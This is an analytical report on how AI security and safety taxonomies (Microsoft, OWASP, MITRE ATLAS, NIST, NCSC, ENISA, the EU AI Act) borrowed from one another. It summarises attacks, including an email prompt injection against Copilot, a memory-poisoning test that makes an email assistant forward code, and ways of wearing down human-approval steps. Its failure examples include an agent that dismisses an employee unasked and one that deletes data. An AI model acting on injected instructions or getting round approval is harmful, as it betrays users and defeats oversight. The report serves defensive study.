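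Microsoft has also provided an example as the victim of an attack, as it did with Tay. OWASP illustrates agent goal hijack with EchoLeak, which targeted Microsoft's Copilot assistant. In the version Sotiropoulos describes, an attacker sends an email with hidden instructions. When the user later asks Copilot to summarise the thread, Copilot sends the conversation and earlier attachments to the attacker.

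### Cisco, Google and the Coalition for Secure AI

Cisco published its Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework in December 2025. Cisco argues that ATLAS, the NIST taxonomy and the OWASP lists each cover only part of the problem, and combines them into one scheme that also includes harmful content. The framework divides attacks into objectives, techniques and sub-techniques, much as ATT&CK does. Any ideas it contains from Microsoft's early work most likely came through ATLAS. Cisco also employed Anderson, who knew Microsoft's work firsthand.

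Google's Secure AI Framework came out in June 2023, weeks before OWASP's first draft. It is mostly advice on extending a company's existing security practices to AI. When Google introduced it, the company named four risks: theft of the model, poisoning of the training data, prompt injection, and extraction of confidential information from the training data. All but prompt injection, which was then nine months old, had long been standard in academic work.

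Google later added a map of 15 risks, which shows where each one enters a system and whether the model's maker or its user should deal with it. Google uses the common academic names "data poisoning" and "model evasion", and uses "rogue actions" for roughly what OWASP calls excessive agency. It also separates "model exfiltration", stealing a model's files, from "model reverse engineering", rebuilding a model from its answers. Siva Kumar and colleagues had wanted readers to see that difference, but Google uses neither of Microsoft's terms for it, and any security engineer could have made the same distinction independently.

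The Coalition for Secure AI could have given Microsoft another channel for spreading its concepts. Google, Microsoft, IBM, NVIDIA and others founded it in July 2024 under OASIS, a standards organisation, to produce shared guidance and tools. The coalition and OWASP share some contributors, including Matt Saner of Amazon Web Services, who sits on the coalition's board and reviewed OWASP's agentic list. However, the coalition used Google's risk map as the starting point for its common map, after Google donated the data in 2025.

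## Government guidance, law and incident-sharing systems

The fullest copy of the 2019 taxonomy outside Microsoft is in MISP, an open-source platform where security teams share reports of threats. MISP added all 17 failures as tags within a week of Microsoft's announcement. Governments borrowed much less. British officials recommended the taxonomy as reading, while other agencies mostly referred to ATLAS or NIST. The EU's own earlier documents can largely explain the attack terms in its AI Act.

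### The MISP tag set

A team that shares a report on MISP can attach tags to it, and other teams can then search for reports with the same tag. Each tag has three parts, which AVID, a public database of AI vulnerabilities, describes as a namespace, a predicate and a value. For a poisoning attack in Microsoft's terms, they are:

- Namespace (the tag set): `failure-mode-in-machine-learning`
- Predicate (a group within the set): `intentionally-motivated-failures-summary`
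- Value (the entry): `2-poisoning-attack`

Alexandre Dulaunoy, one of MISP's lead developers, added the set. His record of the change, *new taxonomy for Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (2019), is dated 11 December 2019, five days after Microsoft announced the taxonomy.

Microsoft's page is clearly the source. The set cites it and repeats its odd sentence about a supply-chain attacker who compromises models "as it is being downloaded for use". The set also keeps Microsoft's division by access rules, which the threat matrix team dropped. Every attack description ends with a sentence on whether the attack violates the traditional notion of access.

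Dulaunoy made two copying mistakes. The entry for adversarial examples in the physical domain has the description for reprogramming, and two entries are numbered 10. A later document with either mistake would probably derive from MISP's version rather than Microsoft's page.

Evidence that anyone uses the tags is much harder to find. Teams often exchange MISP reports in private groups, so a lack of public examples doesn't prove much. But the tag set is still at version 1, with both mistakes uncorrected, which suggests that few people have worked with it closely.

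Analysts also have alternatives to Microsoft's vocabulary. MISP carries MITRE's ATLAS techniques as a separate set, and AVID uses MISP's tag format with its own categories. AVID therefore files the attack on Tay, Microsoft's chatbot, under "Ingest Poisoning" and an ethics heading. MISP made Microsoft's vocabulary available to people who handle incidents, but there is no sign that many of them adopted it.

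### British guidance

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made the clearest official recommendation of the taxonomy. Its *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022) twice referred developers to Microsoft's page and to ATLAS for examples of attacks.

The principles have a different structure, with advice arranged by stage of a machine learning project, from design to disposal. The NCSC "red teamed" a generic project, looking for ways to attack it at each stage. Roke, a technology contractor, worked on the principles. They exclude reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, although two failures on Microsoft's page (reward hacking and side effects) concern such systems.

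Some of the NCSC's wording resembles Microsoft's. The NCSC tells developers to learn about "failure modes" and to plan for a model that fails "either unintentionally or because of an adversary", which is close to the main distinction in Microsoft's taxonomy. The NCSC had evidently read the taxonomy, so it may well have taken the idea from there. The phrase "failure mode" is weak evidence by itself, because engineers used it decades before anyone applied it to machine learning.

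Microsoft's survey of 28 organisations may also have influenced the NCSC's guidance. In 2022, the NCSC wrote that "studies have shown" that many practitioners don't know about these vulnerabilities or lack the right tools to assess them. The point about tools resembles Microsoft's main finding. The revised edition, two years later, supports nearly the same sentence with *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, the 2022 questionnaire study. It credits that study to Cornell University, apparently because Cornell runs the online archive that hosts it. The later citation doesn't establish where the original sentence came from.

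The NCSC published the revision on 22 May 2024, according to DataGuidance (2024). Its *Machine learning principles* list Microsoft's page first among four recommended sources, ahead of NIST's taxonomy, a guide from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), and ATLAS. This order doesn't reflect the sources' influence. The NCSC sorts attacks into evasion, poisoning and privacy, as NIST does for predictive AI, and links its examples to individual ATLAS techniques. It doesn't use Microsoft's term "perturbation attack".

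It also departs from NIST in places. It gives prompt injection as an example of evasion, whereas NIST puts prompt injection in a separate class. It also describes model inversion as a way to extract samples of the training data, which NIST says inversion cannot do.

Some material from the 2020 threat matrix reached the NCSC through ATLAS. The revised principles link to ATLAS's case studies of Proofpoint's email filter, the copying of GPT-2, and Tay, all of which come from the matrix. They also list Counterfit, a free Microsoft tool for testing the security of models.

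The NCSC has since devised its own classification. Digital Watch's *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems* lists seven classes: training data poisoning, malicious training, input manipulation, manipulation of a model's artifacts (such as its stored files), hardware attacks, model inversion and "model characterisation".

The NCSC links each class to one or more of eight goals an attacker might have, such as reconnaissance or wasting the victim's resources. It hopes the paper will provide a common language, as Microsoft hoped its 2019 list would. Of the seven class names, only "model inversion" is also a heading in Microsoft's taxonomy. For further guidance, the NCSC recommends its own publications, those of the standards body ETSI, and the British government's code of practice on AI security, rather than Microsoft's page.

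The government published that voluntary code in January 2025. The *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* cites ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy, and guidance from Britain, the United States and Singapore. The government also published a literature review, Queen's University Belfast's *Study of research and guidance on the cyber security of AI*. The review covers only risks that involve a "willing attacker", so it excludes the accidental failures on Microsoft's list.

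### The international guidelines of 2023

In November 2023, the NCSC and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the *Guidelines for secure AI system development* with 21 partner agencies. The acknowledgements list 17 contributing organisations, including Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, IBM and several universities and research institutes, but not what each contributed.

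The NCSC and CISA guidelines do not cite the 2019 taxonomy. For threats specific to AI, they refer to ATLAS's "Adversarial Machine Learning 101". The threat matrix's primer, which has this title, had lost nearly all of Microsoft's sentences by its release. The guidelines therefore trace back to Microsoft's list, but little of the original text was carried over.

The guidelines also lead to the taxonomy by another two-step route, since they recommend the NCSC's 2022 principles, which recommend Microsoft's page. For particular attacks, the agencies cite researchers directly, with references to the 2016 paper by Tramèr and colleagues on rebuilding a model from its answers and a 2020 article by Franziska Boenisch on recovering training data.

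The 23 agencies' reading list includes NIST's 2019 draft, which NIST had withdrawn eight months before the list was published. The agencies describe the draft as a set of processes for describing the life cycle of AI systems. They use the same words for an ISO standard two entries above it, so somebody evidently pasted the wrong text. Since the agencies overlooked this mistake, the presence or absence of a single reference shouldn't be given too much weight.

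Microsoft is more visible in the agencies' recommended tools, which include Counterfit and PromptBench, a Microsoft project for testing language models. Like NIST's citations of Microsoft's newer research, these listings are not evidence that Microsoft supplied any categories.

### ENISA and ETSI

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published a map of threats to AI two months after the threat matrix came out. The working group behind ENISA's *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020) had 15 members, none from Microsoft. One came from DigitalEurope, a trade association that Microsoft belongs to, and another from Airbus, a partner in the threat matrix. These are possible but rather indirect channels for Microsoft's ideas.

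The report's most visible debt to Microsoft is to a much older idea. ENISA calls STRIDE, Microsoft's 1999 checklist, one of the most prominent methods of threat modelling, and links to Microsoft's page about it. ENISA's own method has five steps:

1. Decide which security properties the system should have.
2. Map its components and their connections.
3. Identify the assets that need protection.
4. Identify threats to those assets.
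5. Check whether the system is vulnerable to them.

In the fourth step, ENISA looks for the relevant "failure modes" of each asset. The phrase could come from the title of Microsoft's taxonomy or from ordinary engineering usage. ENISA adapted its high-level categories from the threat taxonomy it already used for other technologies.

A year later, ENISA drew on academic work for *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021). It collected more than 200 documents, about half of them on security, and checked its findings with the same working group. The report lists six main threats and seven narrower ones.

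ENISA's vocabulary fits well with the idea that its report and Microsoft's taxonomy drew on the same earlier research. ENISA notes that poisoning attacks are "also called causative attacks", a name that Barreno and colleagues used in 2006 but Microsoft's list does not use. It groups model extraction, model inversion and membership inference under "oracle" attacks, in which an attacker sends a model carefully chosen inputs and studies the answers. NIST's 2019 draft had grouped the same three attacks under that heading. ENISA may have taken the grouping from that draft or from the research behind it, but it can't have come from Microsoft's taxonomy, which lists the three separately.

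One of ENISA's narrower threats resembles Microsoft's malicious provider threat. Under "data disclosure", ENISA warns that a company may have to share sensitive data with the outside firm that trains its model. ENISA is concerned about leaks, caused for example by poor access control, rather than deliberate recovery of the data.

ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, was an observer of ENISA's group and had its own group on securing AI. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Mitigation Strategy Report* divides defences into those against attacks on training, such as poisoning and backdoors, and those against attacks at inference, such as evasion. Researchers had used that division since 2006, and Microsoft's taxonomy is organised differently. In April 2025, ETSI turned the British code of practice into an international technical specification, within three months of the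 code's publication.

### Australian and American guidance

The Australian Cyber Security Centre takes its description of data poisoning from NIST's taxonomy. For more on threats to AI and how to manage them, it refers readers to ATLAS and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Any influence Microsoft had on this guidance most likely came through ATLAS.

In October 2025, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published guidance on the AI supply chain, covering training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and outside services. Seven foreign agencies co-signed it, including Britain's NCSC and the US National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA and FBI had also joined CISA in publishing the 2023 guidelines. Because the same agencies repeatedly sign each other's documents, a term that only one team chose can appear in several countries' guidance.

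NIST's taxonomy has become a standard reference for these agencies. The OECD added the 2025 edition to its catalogue of national AI policies in May 2026. NIST released a draft replacement on 9 November 2026 under a new number, SP 2400-102 (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026). Hyrum Anderson, the former Microsoft researcher who co-wrote the two previous editions, is not among the draft's five authors. NIST is taking public comments until 18 December, so Microsoft can still propose changes.

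### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, makes protection against some of these attacks a legal duty. Article 15 applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Where appropriate, their providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to:

- "data poisoning", which manipulates the training data;
- "model poisoning", which manipulates pre-trained components used in training;
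- "adversarial examples" or "model evasion", both meaning inputs designed to make the model err;
- "confidentiality attacks", which the article does not explain.

The article also covers "model flaws", a broad category that can apply even when there is no attacker. One of the recitals, the paragraphs that explain the Act's purpose, mentions membership inference, which would presumably count as a confidentiality attack.

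The table compares these terms with those of Microsoft and the two European agencies. Several of the matches for the Act are interpretations, because its descriptions are short.

| 2019 taxonomy | ENISA, 2021 | NCSC, 2024 | AI Act, Article 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation attack | Evasion | Evasion | Adversarial examples or model evasion |
| Poisoning attack | Poisoning | Poisoning | Data poisoning |
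| Model inversion; membership inference | Oracle | Privacy (data extraction) | Confidentiality attacks |
| Model stealing | Oracle | Privacy (model extraction) | Confidentiality attacks |
| Backdoor | Poisoning | Poisoning | Data poisoning or model poisoning |
| Attacking the supply chain | Compromise of components | Separate principle on supply chains | Model poisoning, in part |

The EU was using some of this language before Microsoft published its list. In April 2019, the European Commission's expert group on AI issued ethics guidelines that named "data poisoning" as a way to attack a system. In July 2020, the group published a checklist of questions for developers about data poisoning, model evasion and model inversion. ENISA drew on the checklist for its 2020 report. DG CONNECT, the Commission department responsible for the AI Act, was an observer in ENISA's working group.

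When the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, the article named only data poisoning, adversarial examples and model flaws. Data poisoning was already in the expert group's guidelines, and "adversarial examples" had been a standard academic term for years. The EU's own documents are therefore the most likely immediate source of the original wording, with academic research behind them.

Negotiators added the other terms before the Act's adoption. "Model evasion" was in the 2020 checklist, but the origin of "model poisoning" is less clear. The primer that Microsoft and MITRE released in October 2020 had rows for both terms, so the negotiators could have found the pair there or in ATLAS. However, the primer used "model poisoning" for contaminating training data, which the Act calls data poisoning. The Act's meaning is closer to what Microsoft in 2019 called attacking the supply chain. This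 difference in meaning makes direct borrowing unlikely.

Companies will need more detail than these few words provide. The Act leaves much of it to European technical standards, but lawyers have also looked to NIST. *How to attack (and defend) an AI system* (2024), a primer on AI security from the law firm Clifford Chance, introduces NIST's taxonomy and the Act together. NIST's definitions could therefore affect how companies read the Act, even though it doesn't require them to use NIST's taxonomy.

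The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties apply in stages. Under the original text, Article 15 applies from 2 August 2026 to most high-risk systems, and from 2 August 2027 to those in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, so the original dates may have changed. The consolidated text contains the current ones.

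## Whether accidents and attacks belong in one taxonomy

The 2019 taxonomy's most unusual choice was to list attacks alongside failures that have no attacker. MISP's tag set kept all 17 failures, but the threat matrix team immediately dropped the six unintentional ones. NIST excluded accidents from both its 2019 draft and its current taxonomy. Microsoft again covered both attacks and accidents in its 2025 taxonomy of failures in AI agents.

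### The case for one list

Siva Kumar and colleagues argued that engineers, incident responders, lawyers and policymakers need to understand how machine learning fails, "whether by the hand of an adversary or due to the inherent design". An incident responder who sees a model give absurd answers may not yet know whether anyone caused them, and would have to assume an attack to use a list that covers only attacks. The researchers also hoped that policymakers would use the categories to distinguish between causes. A law against tampering, for example, would do nothing about a system that nobody had tested properly.

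All six unintentional failures rest on earlier work, most of it from AI safety research:

- Reward hacking: a public collection of cases in which AI systems gamed their rewards.
- Side effects: *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. A robot earns a reward only for moving a box, so it knocks over a vase that stands in the way.
- Distributional shifts: a 2017 paper by Jan Leike and colleagues. They trained two systems to avoid lava in a simulation, but when they moved the lava slightly, the systems failed to avoid it.
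- Common corruption: a 2019 paper by Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich, who found that fog, noise and changes in brightness made image recognition much worse.
- Natural adversarial examples and incomplete testing: Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*.

Microsoft and Harvard's contribution was to list accidents alongside attacks, but they did little to connect the two. They recorded whether each attack harms confidentiality, integrity or availability, but listed every accident as harming the "safety of the system". Microsoft's follow-up work concentrated on attacks. The bug bar covers only the intentional failures, and the 2020 survey left out accidents.

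The line between accidents and attacks is also unclear in places. Researchers find natural adversarial examples by searching ordinary inputs for ones that a model gets wrong. According to the taxonomy, someone can then confuse the system by sending it such an input. Anyone who does this on purpose is an attacker, yet the taxonomy lists these examples under unintentional failures.

Nine days after Microsoft's announcement, Pai (2019) raised another problem in *Failure Modes in ML*, a message to a system safety mailing list. Pai observed that some entries are ways a finished component fails, while others are faults in the development process that could cause such failures, and asked whether it was common to combine the two.

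Pai named no entries, but incomplete testing is an obvious example. A missing test does no harm until the system meets conditions it can't handle, which the taxonomy lists separately as distributional shift. Poisoning is similar, since it happens during training and causes wrong answers later. Separating accidents from attacks would therefore not have solved Pai's problem.

### The case for keeping them apart

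Tabassi and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that design flaws and biased data can also harm a machine learning system, but left these out of scope. In the 2025 edition, Vassilev and colleagues likewise excluded flaws that cause failures "outside the context of adversarial use", such as inaccuracy.

Both teams gave the same reason, that the literature on adversarial machine learning doesn't cover such flaws. This is a good reason for NIST to leave them out of a terminology for that literature, but not an argument against a joint list for engineers or lawyers. Even NIST's boundary is slightly blurred, because the 2025 index of attacks on generative AI includes "misaligned outputs", which a model can also produce without an attacker.

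Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), who are outside NIST, make a more general case for the distinction in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*. They define safety as avoiding unintended harm and security as resisting intentional attacks, and illustrate the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can add a checksum, a number calculated from the message, so that the recipient notices if noise has changed anything. But someone who deliberately alters the message can also recalculate the checksum, so to detect deliberate changes the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key.

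*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) explains why accidents and attacks also require different risk calculations. Engineers can usually estimate how often each accidental fault occurs and minimise the average loss. They try to minimise the maximum loss from attacks, because an attacker will look for the weakest point and keep using it. A fault that occurs by chance once in a million uses may be tolerable until someone learns to trigger it every time.

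The distinction may also matter in court. Qi and colleagues suggest that under US law, a company that built no safeguards could be liable when its model causes harm. If the company followed best practice and a user deliberately bypassed the safeguards, the user's act might break the causal link between the company and the harm. They describe this area of law as unsettled.

Qi and colleagues want organisations to manage both safety and security, but they worry that security gets lost when people use "safety" to cover both. In one technical report on a language model, they found 299 uses of "safety" and five of "security", and none of the five was about AI security in particular. US regulators had a similar problem with medical devices. They already required manufacturers to manage safety risks, but in 2014 they had to issue separate guidance to make sure that manufacturers considered cybersecurity.

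They also admit that intent can be hard to judge. They cite Tay as a case where casual users gave a system hostile inputs out of curiosity or for fun, although the 2019 taxonomy classifies it as poisoning.

### What the Software Engineering Institute asked of NIST

The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University, later a partner in the threat matrix, questioned whether intent was the right test. April Galyardt, Nathan VanHoudnos and a colleague at SEI urged NIST in *Comments on NIST IR 8269* to "adopt a broader perspective" than the academic literature offered.

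They mainly wanted NIST to define attacks in relation to a security policy, the rules about what a particular system must protect. They also wanted it to consider a whole working system, cover more than classifiers, and align its vocabulary with its own cybersecurity terms. They didn't ask it to add a list of accidents.

Their main example is a model that counts the people in a video frame but sometimes misses people in winter hats. At a secure door, the model checks that nobody slips in behind an employee who has a badge and PIN, so missing someone is a security violation. In a pharmacy, the same model counts customers in a queue, and the security policy protects only the count and the customers' identities. Missing someone there makes the figures less accurate but doesn't violate the policy.

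The wearer's intentions do not change either result. Even a hat designed to fool the model would be only a reliability problem in the pharmacy. VanHoudnos (2021) later used a definition of "vulnerability" that follows the same logic. It covers conditions or behaviours that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy" and does not mention an attacker.

SEI's comments also show what a wider view of the system can add. An attacker could tamper with the benchmark data that a company uses to check a deployed model. This might make the model appear to be getting worse, leading the company to waste money retraining it, or it might hide a real decline in the model's performance. According to SEI, the 2019 draft had a label for the first attack but not the second.

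NIST may have accepted part of this advice. SEI listed "adversary goals and objectives" among the terms missing from the draft, and the 2025 edition classifies attacks partly by "attacker goals and objectives". But researchers had long sorted attacks by goal, so NIST could have done this without SEI's suggestion. NIST kept its original position on accidents.

### The missed stop sign

Both sides of the argument have used the example of a self-driving car that misses a stop sign, which makes it a useful test. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), researchers put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The stickers made a model misread it as a sign they had chosen in 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of video frames from a moving vehicle.

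Gilmer and colleagues doubted that an attacker would bother altering a stop sign to fool a self-driving car's model. Knocking the sign over takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. Signs also blow over in the wind, and some junctions lack signs they should have. The car therefore needs a control system that stays safe when its model detects no sign. Siva Kumar and colleagues took their example of incomplete testing from this argument.

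The table adds the 2019 taxonomy's backdoor, which a sticker also triggers. The classifications in the vandal's row are interpretations, since neither document discusses that case.

| Why the car misses the sign | 2019 taxonomy | NIST's 2025 edition | What someone must fix afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers fool a normal model | Adversarial example in the physical domain | Evasion | The sign, and the model's weakness to such stickers |
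| A sticker triggers a hidden backdoor | Backdoor | Backdoor poisoning | The model, and the way the company obtained it |
| A vandal knocks the sign over | Possibly an adversarial example in the physical domain | Probably outside its scope | The sign |
| The wind knocks the sign over | Incomplete testing | Outside its scope | The sign |

The last two rows are awkward for any taxonomy that divides failures by intent. The car faces the same scene in both, and the same fallback would prevent a crash, but the 2019 taxonomy would probably put one case under attacks and the other under accidents. The joint list is more useful to the car's designers, who might never consider a missing sign if they worked only from a list of attacks on models.

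Separating accidents from attacks is more useful for people estimating the risk. They can use past records to estimate how often signs fall over, but not how often stickers will appear, because an attacker chooses the junction and can change the sticker's design after the manufacturer fixes the model.

Later tests on commercial systems give the designers' view some support. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) found that published attacks could succeed 100% of the time against certain functions of certain systems, but often failed on others, and that overall success was much lower than expected. One likely reason is that commercial systems commonly store the locations of signs they have detected. Their designers probably added this feature to make ordinary driving more reliable, and it seems to have made the cars harder to attack as well.

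### Microsoft's taxonomy of agent failures

In April 2025, Microsoft's AI Red Team published a taxonomy of failures in AI agents, which Siva Kumar co-wrote. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) presents the taxonomy as a continuation of the 2019 list and the threat matrix. It describes the matrix as a record of "security failures", while the new taxonomy also covers safety.

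*Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, lists 27 failures. It labels a failure "novel" if it is unique to agents, and "existing" if it also occurs in other AI systems but is more likely or more harmful in agents.

| | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 4 failures, such as an agent that puts its task ahead of people's safety | 6 failures, such as a malicious agent that impersonates a legitimate one |
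| Existing | 7 failures, such as hallucinations and users' emotional attachment to an agent | 10 failures, such as memory poisoning and indirect prompt injection |

The important change from 2019 is that Microsoft separates the two groups by what the failure damages. Siva Kumar and colleagues had separated them by whether someone caused the failure on purpose. Under Bryan and colleagues' definitions, security failures reduce the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the system, while safety failures typically harm users or society.

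Some security failures need no attacker. In the example of "excessive agency", a manager asks an agent for advice about an underperforming employee. The agent has full access to the personnel system, decides that dismissal is the best solution, and dismisses the employee without asking the manager. This looks more like harm to a person than damage to the system, so classifying it as a security failure is odd even by Microsoft's own definition.

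None of the 27 failures shares a name with any of the six unintentional failures from 2019, though some of the ideas are similar. In one example, much like that of the robot and the vase, an agent has to add entries to a nearly full database, so it deletes all the existing entries to make room.

The authors describe their method as a failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways a system can fail and the effects of each failure. They keep eight effects, such as denial of service and loss of knowledge, separate from the failures. But Pai's complaint still applies to some entries. "Incorrect permissions" and "insufficient isolation" are mistakes in building a system, and they do harm only when they allow something else to happen.

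Microsoft compiled the list from tests of its own agents, reviews by teams across the company, and interviews with outside developers. According to the announcement, the interviews came last and served to "polish" the taxonomy, but according to the paper they came first, so it is hard to tell how much outsiders shaped the categories. Microsoft left out failures that agents inherit from their underlying models, and it doesn't consider the list exhaustive.

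### The memory-poisoning experiment

The paper's case study tests an email assistant that can decide what to store in its memory. Bryan and colleagues built it with GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. For each incoming email, the assistant could reply to it, ignore it or notify the user. The researchers prepared 30 test emails, ten for each action, and all ten that called for a reply concerned the company's internal code.

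The attack had three steps:

1. The attacker sent an ordinary-looking email with an extra instruction to forward future replies about code to an outside address.
2. The assistant stored the instruction in its memory.
3. When a later email about code arrived, the assistant retrieved the instruction and forwarded the correspondence to the attacker.

The attack worked in four cases out of ten and failed in the other six because the assistant hadn't checked its memory before replying. When the researchers changed the assistant's standing instructions to encourage it to check every time, the attack's success rate rose to more than 80%. The assistant continued to handle unrelated emails correctly, so a user would have had little reason to suspect anything.

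With so few emails and only one model, these percentages are weak evidence of how often such attacks would succeed elsewhere. The reason for the increase is more informative. A developer might well fix an assistant that forgets to consult its memory just to make it more reliable, without thinking about attackers. Here, that fix more than doubled the attack's success rate. If one team worked from a list of accidents and another from a list of attacks, both could easily miss that the fix helped the attacker.

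### The 2026 revision

Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) announced version 2.0 of the taxonomy in June. By then the red team had spent a year testing agents in use, and agents had changed quickly. OpenClaw, the open-source agent that CTID also investigated, had launched in January, and an early audit found 512 vulnerabilities in it. Developers had also widely adopted the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to outside tools. The public register of vulnerabilities gained 99 entries for MCP-related software in 2025.

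The revision adds seven failures:

- Agentic supply chain compromise: an outside component, such as a tool description, contains instructions that change an agent's behaviour without any malicious code.
- Goal hijacking: instructions that look like part of a legitimate task redirect the agent's final goal.
- Inter-agent trust escalation: a compromised agent claims a false identity or extra permissions, and the agent that assigns the work doesn't check.
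- Visual attack on a computer-use agent: content on the screen, such as text too small for people to read, gives instructions to an agent that operates a computer.
- Session context contamination: an attacker introduces information early in a session that biases the agent's later decisions.
- MCP or plugin abuse: a malicious server exploits the trust built into these connections, for example by overriding the behaviour of other servers.
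- Capability or architecture disclosure: an agent reveals its tools, its hidden instructions or the rules for when it needs a person's approval.

The first six all involve an attacker. The seventh can happen when anyone asks, but Microsoft includes it mainly because the answers help attackers plan. The company added nothing comparable about bias, hallucinations or emotional attachment, probably because its evidence came from a year of work by red-team staff, who play the attacker and so mostly uncover attacks. Microsoft would need reports from ordinary use to learn as much about accidents.

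Microsoft reports that the most consistently exploited weakness was human approval, the step where an agent must ask a person before acting. Testers wore people down with repeated requests, or split a harmful action into small steps that each seemed harmless. In several tests, the whole attack ran without human involvement once the agent had started. Microsoft describes frequency with phrases such as "very high frequency" and gives no counts, so outsiders can't compare the weaknesses precisely.

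Covering accidents and attacks together seems most useful for human approval. Microsoft's 2025 taxonomy lists "human-in-the-loop bypass" under security and "insufficient intelligibility for meaningful consent" under safety. In the safety example, an agent asks permission to send an email but doesn't tell the user who will receive it or what it contains. The user agrees, and a sensitive document goes to the wrong people. Microsoft now recommends generating approval requests from the action the agent is about to take rather than from the agent's description of it. That should help whether an attacker has made the description misleading or the agent has left it vague by accident.

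### Whether others now combine safety and security

There is little evidence so far that other organisations have adopted Microsoft's agent taxonomy. Its clearest outside connection is to OWASP, whose agentic list two of the taxonomy's authors helped review, but the documented borrowing is by Microsoft from OWASP.

The practice of covering accidents and attacks together has spread further than the taxonomy itself. OWASP's agentic list includes rogue agents, which can arise without an attacker, and Cisco's framework covers harmful content as well as attacks. Lin and colleagues note that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* uses "safety" broadly enough to include malicious use. They think this causes confusion and would prefer separate terms. ATLAS and NIST's taxonomy still focus on adversaries, and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework treats safety and security as separate characteristics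 of a trustworthy system.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) offers a way to combine accidents and attacks without hiding the difference. It treats intent as one of several properties of a risk, each with its own countermeasures. Countermeasures for deliberate misuse include checking customers' identities, and those for accidents include analysing the causes of past incidents. A separate property records whether the AI succeeded at something people didn't want or failed at something they wanted. Under such a scheme, the sticker attack and the wind accident could share an entry for a missed stop sign and differ only in the field for intent.

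## Which names became common and which Microsoft ideas did not spread

Most of these frameworks now use much the same names for poisoning, model inversion, membership inference, backdoors and supply-chain attacks. Academic researchers had used all five names before Microsoft published its list in 2019. Where Microsoft chose a less common term, such as "perturbation attack", the other bodies generally chose a different one.

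The table gives the wording from MITRE ATLAS (July 2026 edition), NIST (2025 edition), and OWASP's lists for machine learning, language models and agents. "Microsoft only" means MITRE, NIST and OWASP do not use the name for a category, even if academic researchers coined it.

| Concept | 2019 taxonomy | ATLAS | NIST taxonomy | OWASP's lists | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Perturbation attack | Evade AI Model | Evasion | Input manipulation | Shared idea, rival names |
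| Poisoning | Poisoning attack | Training Data Poisoning; Poison AI Model | Data poisoning; model poisoning | Data poisoning; model poisoning | Shared name |
| Model inversion | Model inversion | Invert AI Model | Reconstruction, which includes model inversion | Model inversion | Shared name |
| Membership inference | Membership inference | Infer Training Data Membership | Membership inference | Membership inference | Shared name |
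| Model extraction | Model stealing | Extract AI Model; Train Proxy via Replication | Model extraction | Model theft | Shared idea, rival names |
| Backdoor | Backdoor ML | Insert Backdoor Trigger | Backdoor poisoning | Transfer learning attack, in part | Shared name, except at OWASP |
| Supply-chain attack | Attacking the ML supply chain | AI Supply Chain Compromise | Supply chain attacks | Supply chain attacks | Shared name |
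| Software dependencies | Exploit software dependencies | AI Software, under supply chain | Outside its scope | Supply chain attacks | Shared idea, rival names |
| Physical adversarial example | Adversarial example in physical domain | Physical Environment Access; Physical Countermeasures | Evasion | No separate entry | Shared idea, rival names |
| Reprogramming | Reprogramming ML system | Prompt injection and jailbreak, in part | Prompt injection and misuse, in part | Prompt injection and agent goal hijack, in part | Microsoft only |

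A shared name can cover different attacks. Vassilev and colleagues separate membership inference, which concerns one record, from property inference, which concerns the training data as a whole. MITRE puts both under "Infer Training Data Membership". *OWASP ML and LLM*, a set of personal study notes, matches OWASP's membership inference entry to that ATLAS technique. The match works from OWASP to ATLAS, but someone translating an ATLAS record back into OWASP's terms could mistake property inference for membership inference.

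Agreement on a name also doesn't show that attackers use the method. Model inversion and membership inference are two of the most widely shared names, but MITRE rates these attacks as only "feasible". It rates evasion, training data poisoning, model extraction and supply-chain compromise as "realized" in actual incidents.

MITRE still changes its names, too. The July 2026 edition has an entry called "Training Data Poisoning", but another entry in the same file links to it as "Poison Training Data". Both names have the identifier AML.T0020, so a company that stores identifiers as well as names can follow such changes.

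### Copying a credit-scoring model

Siva Kumar and colleagues illustrated model stealing with a credit-risk model that ran on BigML, an online machine learning service. Tramèr and colleagues had copied the model with 1,150 queries within ten minutes.

In the general method MITRE describes, an attacker sends a model many inputs, records its answers, and uses them as labels to train a separate model that imitates the original. For a credit model, each input would be an applicant's details and each answer would be a rating.

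Siva Kumar and colleagues say the copy has the same functionality as the original. Vassilev and colleagues are more cautious, citing research showing that exact extraction is impossible and that even building a functionally equivalent copy is NP-hard, meaning no known method can do it quickly in every case. A particular model, such as the one on BigML, could still be copied quickly.

The frameworks differ in how they name this attack, where they put it and what harm they associate with it:

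| Scheme | Name | Group | Harm or purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 taxonomy | Model stealing | Intentional failures that don't violate access rules | Loss of confidentiality |
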